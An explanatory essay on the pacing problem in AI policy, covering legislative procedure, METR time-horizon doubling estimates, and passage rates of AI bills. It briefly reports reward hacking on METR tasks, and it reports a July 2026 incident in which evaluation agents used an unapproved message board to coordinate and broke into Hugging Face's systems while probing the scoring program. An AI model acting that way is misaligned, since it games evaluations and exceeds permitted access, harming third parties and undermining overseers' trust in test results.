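# Whether AI policy can keep pace with AI progress, and how legislators are lobbied on AI risk

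## The steps between a proposal and a law that binds AI developers

AI policy is the laws, regulations and official standards through which governments try to influence how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies release new models every few months, while a statute often takes years to pass and then more time before it binds anyone. Whether policy can arrive in time to matter and what people can change by contacting legislators both depend on how a proposal becomes law, because every step takes time and gives somebody a chance to stop the proposal.

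### A bill in the US Congress

Both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, must pass the same text before the President can sign it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual sequence and notes that many bills do not follow it.

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The bill then goes to committee, a panel of members who specialise in a subject. In the House, the Speaker sends it to every committee with authority over some part of it, so an AI bill covering trade, defence and liability could go to several at once. The Senate normally sends a bill to only one. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair decides which get formal attention. The committee may hold a hearing on those bills, where agencies, companies and interest groups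 testify. The more important procedural step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on changes to the text and then on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote.

A bill that clears committee goes onto a calendar but may never reach a vote. In the House, majority-party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but the bill then needs a two-thirds vote to pass. Otherwise, the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, sets the terms of debate for the bill, which can then pass by a simple majority.

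Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. A minority can therefore block a bill by threatening to talk indefinitely (a filibuster). To end debate, 16 senators file a motion for cloture, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and usually 60 of the 100 senators must agree. Supporters may need 60 votes twice, first to begin considering the bill and again to end debate on it. The Senate can move faster by unanimous consent, but any one senator can object.

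If the two chambers pass different versions, they trade amendments or appoint a joint conference committee to write a compromise, and both then vote on the result. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber but seldom does, so the President's objections tend to shape a bill well before it reaches the White House. If a bill doesn't complete all these steps within one two-year Congress, it lapses and its sponsor has to introduce it again.

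Much of this slowness is deliberate. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008) describes the legislative process as a brake on passion and overreaction that works well when society changes gradually.

### State legislatures, the EU and the UK

US state legislatures follow much the same path as Congress, with committees, two chambers (except in Nebraska, which has one) and a governor in the President's place. They differ mainly in pace. Few state chambers have anything like the Senate's 60-vote hurdle, so a party that controls both chambers and the governorship can pass a bill within a single session. But many legislatures sit for only part of the year, and Texas's meets in regular session only every second year. Federal law can also displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Congress can write preemption explicitly into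 a statute, and courts can also find it where a state rule conflicts with a federal one.

In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet in sessions known as trilogues to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. No president can veto it, and no single committee chair can block a proposal as easily as in Washington, but the negotiations take time. Once an EU regulation applies, it binds companies in every member state without further votes in national parliaments.

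A UK bill goes through a fixed series of readings and detailed examination in the House of Commons and again in the unelected House of Lords. The Lords can delay most Commons bills for about a year but cannot block them for good, and the monarch's assent is a formality. Because the government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable, it can pass a bill in weeks. The fate of a UK proposal therefore depends mostly on whether ministers choose to introduce it. Bills from ordinary members seldom become law without government help.

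### Five dates in the life of a law

Journalists often write that a government "has regulated" AI, and the phrase can refer to any of five moments, years apart. The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, is an example.

| Date | What it marks | The AI Act, for general-purpose models | Full months since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A formal text exists | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
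| Passage | The last legislative body approves it | 21 May 2024 | 37 |
| Entry into force | The text becomes part of the law | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First duty | A company must do something | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| First possible penalty | A regulator can punish a company for not doing it | 2 August 2026 | 63 |

The first date comes from the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The second comes from the official file, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, which also records the Parliament's vote ten weeks earlier, on 13 March 2024. The rest are in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, so counting from the proposal, if anything, credits the drafters with more foresight than they had.

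The last two rows matter most for judging whether a law binds a frontier developer. Companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had legal duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine them for ignoring those duties. Makers of older models were given until 2027 to comply, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that since August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

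Duties in the same statute can also start on different dates. The Act's bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, six months before the rules for general-purpose models. It is less clear when penalties for breaking those bans began. Under the legal text, reproduced as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, most of the penalties chapter applies from August 2025, but the Commission's timeline puts the start of enforcement in August 2026. Stieffatre offers a likely reason for the difference: sanctions had to wait until member states had named the authorities that would apply them.

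Start dates can also change after a law passes. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps police assess whether someone will reoffend, until December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover now start in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

American and British laws have the same five dates under different names. Most new California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year. In the UK, an Act often lets ministers choose when its sections take effect, and some do not take effect for years.

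### Why moving faster is only half an answer

The gap between that calendar and the release schedule of AI companies is an instance of the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the laws meant to govern it. The law professor Gary Marchant made this argument about emerging technologies in general in 2011. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), published by the Carnegie Council, he describes technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He gives the example of nanotechnology. Some participants in discussions he attended fifteen years earlier had insisted that only binding law would be adequate, but the United States still had no law specific to the field when he wrote.

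In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg points out that governments can narrow the gap between AI progress and policy either by speeding up oversight or by slowing the development or deployment of the technology. She considers the first less controversial and more clearly within legislators' reach, but objects to dismissing the second outright.

Legislating quickly can mean acting before a technology's effects are known. The classic statement of this problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, and hard to steer by the time they are known, which others later named the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent,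 control has become costly and slow". This is largely because companies, workers and customers organise themselves around a technology once it spreads, and then have reasons to resist changes to it.

Cars show how the two ideas conflict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. Someone worried about pacing would conclude that the law should have come sooner. But in the first years of motoring, when the industry was small enough for the law to shape, legislators had little way of knowing what the exhaust from millions of vehicles would do to city air, and a strict early law might well have addressed a different concern.

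Control of car pollution eventually caught up, and the article treats this as evidence that the dilemma is real but not hopeless. But it counts catching up late as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. According to the article, risks are also harder to manage when they come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that seems to fit general-purpose AI well.

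Much of the dispute over AI law is about this condition, and the comparison with cars does not settle it. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting, because early statutes get details wrong and then stay in place through inertia. It recommends relying first on courts, which can apply existing rules on negligence, defective products and defamation to AI as cases arise. That is reasonable if courts can compensate people for the harms afterwards. Campaigners who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks and that does not exist yet, expect harms that nobody could undo, so they consider a late law little better than none.

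Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to keep decisions correctable. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect the rest of his advice, which included keeping several technical options open and preventing any one of them from becoming too entrenched to change. The nearest legal equivalent is a rule that can be revised without a new statute. Delegated rules are binding rules that an agency or executive makes under powers granted by statute. In the EU, for instance, the Commission can amend non-essential parts of some laws this way, subject to objection by the Parliament or the Council. Soft law, which consists of standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but that courts cannot enforce as law, is generally quicker to write and change, and easier to ignore.

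### Lobbying, constituents and elections

People can try to influence these steps in broadly three ways. One is direct lobbying, in which an organisation contacts legislators or their staff to influence policy. An AI company lobbies directly when it meets committee staff to argue over a definition, as does a safety charity when it asks the same staff for a stricter one. Under US federal law, organisations that do enough direct lobbying must register and report what they spend on it.

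Constituent contact is a call, letter, email or visit to a legislator from someone they represent. It requires no registration or expertise. Campaign groups often organise it by giving their members a telephone number and suggested wording, but the message still comes from a voter. An American has only one representative and two senators, so most people who care about an AI bill cannot contact, as constituents, the committee chair who decides whether it gets a markup.

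Election spending is money that people or organisations use to influence who wins a seat. In the United States, much of it passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. British law caps what candidates, parties and outside campaigners can spend. Election spending can also influence legislators already in office, since a member who expects hostile advertising may take it into account before voting.

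The three overlap in practice, and a single company or campaign may use all of them on one bill. Direct lobbying continues after the President signs the bill, while agencies write delegated rules and standards bodies settle technical details, when few constituents are still writing letters.

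## How to compare the speed of AI progress with the speed of lawmaking

The comparison requires the dates in a law's history and a measure of what AI systems can do, taken often enough to show how fast it grows. If the measure grows exponentially, it doubles in a fixed period, called the doubling time. Dividing the time the law took by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that happened while legislators worked. Raising 2 to that power gives the factor by which the measure grew over the same period.

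### A worked example from California

The most often cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure and came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster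 than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that growth may have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every four months.

In California, for example, a state senator introduced SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at frontier developers, on 7 February 2024. The governor vetoed it, and a narrower successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, 694 days (about 23 months) after SB 1047 was introduced. Over 23 months, the horizon grows roughly 10-fold if it doubles every seven months (about 3.3 doublings) and roughly 54-fold if it doubles every four months (5.75 doublings).

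In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024 (METR, 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press account of that update, which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

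| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doublings between SB 1047 and SB 53 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, models since 2019 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 5.3 | 39-fold |
| 4 months | METR's early estimate for 2024 | 5.75 | 54-fold |
| 3.6 months | Press account of the November 2026 update | 6.4 | 84-fold |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 7.8 | 220-fold |

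For an interval that has already ended, nobody strictly needs a doubling time, because the measured horizons at either end will do. In METR's January table, the best model on sale when SB 1047 appeared was a version of GPT-4 with a horizon of 3.6 minutes. The best by the time SB 53 took effect was Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. That is 89-fold growth, well above the two round figures. (METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth.)

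The choice of dates affects the comparison about as much as the choice of doubling time. Counting from SB 1047 measures how long California took to act on the issue. SB 53 itself took about 12 months from introduction to effect, during which the horizon would have grown 3-fold at the slower rate and 8-fold at the faster one. For the EU AI Act, the horizon would grow 4-fold or 11-fold in the 14 months between passage and the first duty on general-purpose models, and 13-fold or 91-fold in the 26 months between passage and the first possible fine for breaching that duty. An advocate can make the law look slow by counting from the proposal to the first possible fine, or quick by stopping the count at passage.

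The doubling time should also come from the same period as the law. The Commission could first fine makers of general-purpose models 63 months after the 2021 proposal, so a seven-month doubling time gives nine doublings, or 512-fold growth. The four-month rate would give more than 50,000-fold growth over those 63 months, but METR suggested that rate only for 2024 onwards.

To estimate what sort of models a pending bill will apply to, it is usually best to count the time from today to the first date on which a regulator could punish a company under it. This assumes that the bill passes, and few do. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation* found that only 4.23 percent of US AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 reached any final outcome.

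### Why the result is fragile

Because growth is exponential, a small error in the doubling time can produce a large error in estimated growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Even so, a 10 percent error in a four-month doubling time puts California's figure anywhere between 37-fold and 84-fold. The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the doubling time, and a systematic error in the human timings could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, an error that scales every horizon equally does not affect the growth estimate.

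Changing the tasks affects the measured growth as well as the individual horizons. On METR's older task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, a 34-fold increase. The newer set gives an 89-fold increase for the same two models, mostly because its estimate for GPT-4 is less than half as long. METR considers the newer set an improvement but says it chose the added tasks without rigid selection criteria.

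The January task set was also close to its ceiling, since the latest models could already do most of it. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's early March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her guess was much too low. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes longer tasks, and according to Faisal's article, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week. But the human times for many of the new tasks are estimated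 rather than timed, so the higher ceiling doesn't remove the uncertainty.

Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches, other AI models and manual checks, and human reviewers decide how to rescore suspicious runs. The more often a model cheats, the more its time horizon depends on those decisions.

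Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be hard to interpret, because equal multiples of it are not equal gains in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a developer than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases. The horizon was 3.6 minutes at the start of California's interval, so a good part of its growth was in the easier range. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no capability measure has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. A horizon 54 times as long therefore does not mean that a model is 54 times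 as capable, let alone 54 times as dangerous.

The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests into one score. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This growth is steadier than METR's shrinking doubling times suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 percent success, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. The two measures roughly agree on the current speed, but it is unclear whether progress is still accelerating.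 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Ramez Naam argues that tests of this kind exaggerate what AI does in real work. Using figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their staff's use of AI, he estimates that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from test scores would predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

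OpenAI's data are less discouraging at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a 23 percent success rate had at least doubled in seven months. This evidence is weak because, as iXBT's report notes, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But it suggests that the tests overstate the level of ability by more than they overstate its growth.

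There is some evidence that the doubling time is getting shorter. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can check little of this. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the speed-up by higher spending. If the doubling time did fall from four months to two, growth during a two-year legislative process would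 rise from 64-fold to about 4,000-fold, but that figure is not a sound basis for planning.

The calculation is best used for an order-of-magnitude estimate. It can show that a one-year delay differs greatly from a five-year delay, but it can't give the exact factor by which a particular bill will be too late. A campaigner who quotes one figure to a legislator's staff should expect them to ask for the other rows of the table.

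### Whether law should follow capability or adoption

Some critics think the calculation should instead measure diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, because that is what the law has to keep up with. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI affects society when organisations put it to use, which happens slowly because firms have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who hold this view prefer to look at market indicators.

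*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If growth continued at that rate, adoption would double about every 28 months. Over California's 23 months, it would grow 1.8-fold, compared with 10-fold or 54-fold for the time horizon. By this measure, the state was hardly late. The survey is a limited measure of speed, though, because it counts a firm that uses a chatbot once the same as one that runs its whole business on AI, and because a share can't keep doubling once it nears 100 percent.

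METR's November update gives the diffusion camp some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. If models remain weak at tasks where success is hard to check, firms will find it harder to give them whole jobs, and legislators will have more time.

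People who worry about severe risks reply that a model can do harm before many firms have adopted it. Their best recent example is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

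The attack happened without any customer buying or installing anything, so nobody could have foreseen it from an adoption survey. The European Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until 2 August, 20 days after the attack ended. Even an earlier start might not have helped, because the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market, and this was an internal test.

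Those who see AI as a normal technology can fairly reply that this was a breach of one company, that OpenAI identified the cause within about a week, and that laws on computer intrusion and negligence existed long before AI agents did. The incident doesn't show that a catastrophe is near, but it does show that adoption can't be the only measure of AI's pace, at least for harms that start inside the companies building the models. Those companies are also the most eager users of their own models. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62 percent more than in September.

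The better measure of AI progress depends on the harm a proposal addresses. Harm from unfair hiring software and large-scale job losses require many employers to adopt the technology, so a legislator working on those can reasonably watch the Census series on adoption. Cyberattacks and the loss of control over a model during testing require only one developer, so the capability measures are more relevant to them, despite their faults.

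### What "keeping pace" would mean

People who say that AI law must keep pace with AI progress rarely explain how to tell whether it has. Governments and experts have not agreed on a standard for adequate AI regulation. Most international comparisons count laws, strategies and published frameworks, but a government could double its count without making anyone safer. In banking, by contrast, the international Basel accords turn the vague aim that banks should be safe into minimum ratios of capital to risk, which an auditor can check.

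People use "pacing problem" to describe different gaps. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, records participants at its discussions using the term for the gap between law and technology, for safety research falling behind capabilities, and for slow technical standards. One participant complained that an international standard on AI risk management had taken four to five years to develop. Even much faster lawmaking would close only the gap between law and technology.

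A claim about keeping pace becomes testable once it names dates or events that someone can look up. Several versions are possible.

| Version of "keeping pace" | What to check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The duty binds before any company deploys the capability it addresses | First day of the duty; first use of a model with that capability | Duties too vague to break |
| A regulator can punish a breach by that date | First possible penalty | Powers that nobody uses |
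| Officials can revise the rule within a year | Time taken by the last revision | Revisions that weaken the rule |
| Protection applies before a set share of the affected sector adopts the technology | An adoption survey | Harm during development |
| The regulator learns of a serious incident within a set number of days | Date of the incident; date of the report | Harm that is over in hours |

The first version of the test is the most useful for judging a bill. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the AI Act failed the test by 32 months for chatbots of that kind. The same duties could still pass for a capability that no model has yet. Applying the test to such a capability requires the bill or its supporters to describe it precisely enough for a tester to recognise, for instance as an agent that can break into a defended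 computer network without human help. "Deploys" should also cover a company's use of a model on its own premises. Otherwise a law could pass the test without applying to an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

The test is easy to game with broad language. A duty written today to "manage AI risks responsibly" would pass because it would take effect before any future capability arrived, but it might not change how companies behave. One safeguard is to ask what a company would have to do, or stop doing, on the day the duty starts, and whether an inspector could tell if the company hadn't complied.

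Sceptics of new AI statutes can use the same test to argue that the law has never fallen behind. Dickinson and Frazier, who would rely first on the courts, could say that negligence law already binds every developer before it deploys anything. They would be right about the dates. Their disagreement with safety campaigners is then about whether a duty that courts enforce only after someone is harmed is enough, and measuring doubling times cannot settle that.

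## Where AI bills stall and how long the surviving ones take

Most AI bills never get a vote, and few impose a duty. In the US Congress, they usually stall in committee. State legislatures pass a larger share of their AI bills, and the best-known American laws on frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois.

### AI bills in Congress

*From Proposals to Enactment*, a conference poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, reports the same figure as *Position*, that 4.23 percent of US AI bills reached a final outcome, and explains how the bills were counted. The researchers used Congress.gov, the official database, to record how far 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025 had got. Of these, 89 had stalled in committee, 26 had seen no action since their introduction, 14 had expired, and 13 had reached a chamber's calendar and stopped there. Congress had passed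 three, none of them on AI safety, and rejected one.

In the poster, a bill has reached a final outcome if Congress passed it or rejected it. That describes four of the 150 bills, or 2.7 percent, and the poster does not explain where the 4.23 figure comes from. Its categories also add up to 146 bills, not 150. On either figure, Congress almost never rejects an AI bill openly. Members let it stall instead, which spares them a recorded vote.

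The low passage rate of AI bills may have little to do with AI. Khan and colleagues put the rate for all bills at 6.25 percent, which would mean AI bills do somewhat worse than average. But *US Congress Legislature*, a tally by the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress and only 275 completed. That is 1.4 percent, compared with 2 percent for AI bills (three of 150). The comparison is rough because LegiScan counts every kind of measure, and with one fewer success AI bills would fall just below its average.

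Many of the bills were also still pending when the count stopped. The Congress that began in January 2025 had 16 months left, so a bill introduced that spring could appear as stalled even though its committee might still take it up. According to a June 2026 copy of LegiScan's figures, that Congress had completed 101 of 16,767 measures, or 0.6 percent, less than half the final rate of the previous Congress. The share of AI bills that fail will therefore probably turn out slightly lower than the poster implies, though still very high.

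*Position* attributes the stalling mainly to "committee pigeonholing" (the chair never schedules the bill), the difficulty of coordinating several sponsors, and legislators knowing less about the technology than the companies do. The claim about sponsors is surprising, since campaigners usually treat a long list of cosponsors as a sign of strength. Khan and colleagues used a statistical model to test whether twelve characteristics of a bill predicted stalling. Only the number of sponsors stood out, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The researchers suggest that a broad coalition brings more debate.

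The evidence for this is thin. The p-value is 0.027, so a result this strong would turn up about 3 times in 100 if sponsors made no difference. But with twelve characteristics tested, the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck is more than one in four, unless the p-value was already corrected for that. Another possible explanation is that members readily add their names to bills they don't expect to move. Campaigners therefore have no reason to turn cosponsors away.

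### Two hurdles in the states

In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues examined 1,419 AI bills introduced across all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. They used a two-stage "hurdle" model. The first stage estimates what separates bills that get a floor vote from those that don't, and the second estimates what separates bills that then become law from those that fail. A single model would blur the two stages, because a factor that helps a bill get out of committee may not help it afterwards.

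Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote for AI bills, while bipartisan support decided whether they became law. States enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

North Carolina's House Bill 934 shows how a bill can stall in committee. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in the state, one committee reported favourably on the bill on 29 April 2025 and a second did so a week later. The bill then went to the election law committee and has stayed there, though nobody has voted it down. It is hard to tell from such a history whether the committee caused the failure, because leaders who want to stop a bill can send it to a committee they expect not to act on it. In that case the sponsor would gain little from a different referral unless the leaders also changed their minds.

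A bill can also meet opposition from its sponsor's own party, even after winning cross-party support in committee. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee cleared the bill without dissent. On 12 February the Republican White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), he plans to bring the bill back next session.

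Other counts roughly support the eightfold difference. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) gives about 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By either count, about 12 percent became law. That is eight or nine times LegiScan's rate for all measures in Congress, and about six times the rate for the 150 federal AI bills. State legislatures tend to pass a larger share of their bills on any subject, so much of this gap probably isn't specific to AI.

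Some types of AI bill also pass more often than others. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 bills from 2025 by theme. Of the 114 bills on what they call responsible governance, 44 (38.6 percent) had passed by 20 October 2025. They suspect that these were mostly routine proposals to set up institutions, which few people oppose. Of the bills on transparency and trust, 15.5 percent had passed and 80 percent were still active. Bills to protect individuals did worst. A bill that puts duties on companies is therefore less likely to pass than the average AI bill.

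Denford and colleagues also found that richer and better-educated states had more failed AI bills, while states with stronger business conditions had fewer. They suggest that local companies supply experts who improve the drafting, but also that powerful tech industries may slow bills in wealthy Democratic-leaning states. Both explanations could be true, but with only 50 states and few bills that had passed or failed, their method can't show what caused these patterns.

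### Five laws and their dates

The table uses the same five stages as before. It gives the EU AI Act three rows because its duties start at different times.

| Law | Proposal | Passage | Entry into force | First duty | First possible penalty | Full months, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 Apr 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | 63 |
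| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 21 Apr 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Dec 2027 (originally 2 Aug 2026) | 2 Dec 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 21 Apr 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Aug 2028 (originally 2 Aug 2027) | 2 Aug 2028 | 87 |
| California SB 1047 | 7 Feb 2024 | 29 Aug 2024 | Vetoed 29 Sept 2024 | – | – | – |
| California SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 13 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 11 |
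| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | June 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 21 |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | By July 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | – | – | – |

Dashes mark stages that SB 1047 never reached and, for Illinois, dates that remain unconfirmed.

**The EU AI Act.** Negotiation took up most of the 37 months between proposal and passage. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, 26 months after the proposal. They reached a deal in December 2023, and formal approval took another five months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this process, and the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act in 2023 to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If the EU had moved faster, it would have passed the Act without rules for these models, which now get most of the attention. *AI Safety* (2024), which compares the drafts, criticizes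 the considerable changes in wording by December 2023 and says that protecting people from harms such as opaque decisions had become secondary to a newer concern with AI safety.

The later delays to the high-risk rules have a different cause. The Parliament backed new dates by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and the stated aim was to leave time for guidance and technical standards, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Otherwise, companies would have had to comply with requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, takes the 16-month delay as a sign that regulators lacked the capacity to meet the Act's goals.

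**California.** SB 53 took effect 694 days after its predecessor, SB 1047, was introduced, and a veto caused about a year of that delay. Legislators passed SB 1047 in under seven months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, in a message that ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank, cites. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and he asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. He signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. If he had signed SB 1047, most of it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, less than 11 months after its introduction. The extra year produced a narrower law that the governor would accept, and people who thought SB 1047 was badly designed would consider the delay worthwhile.

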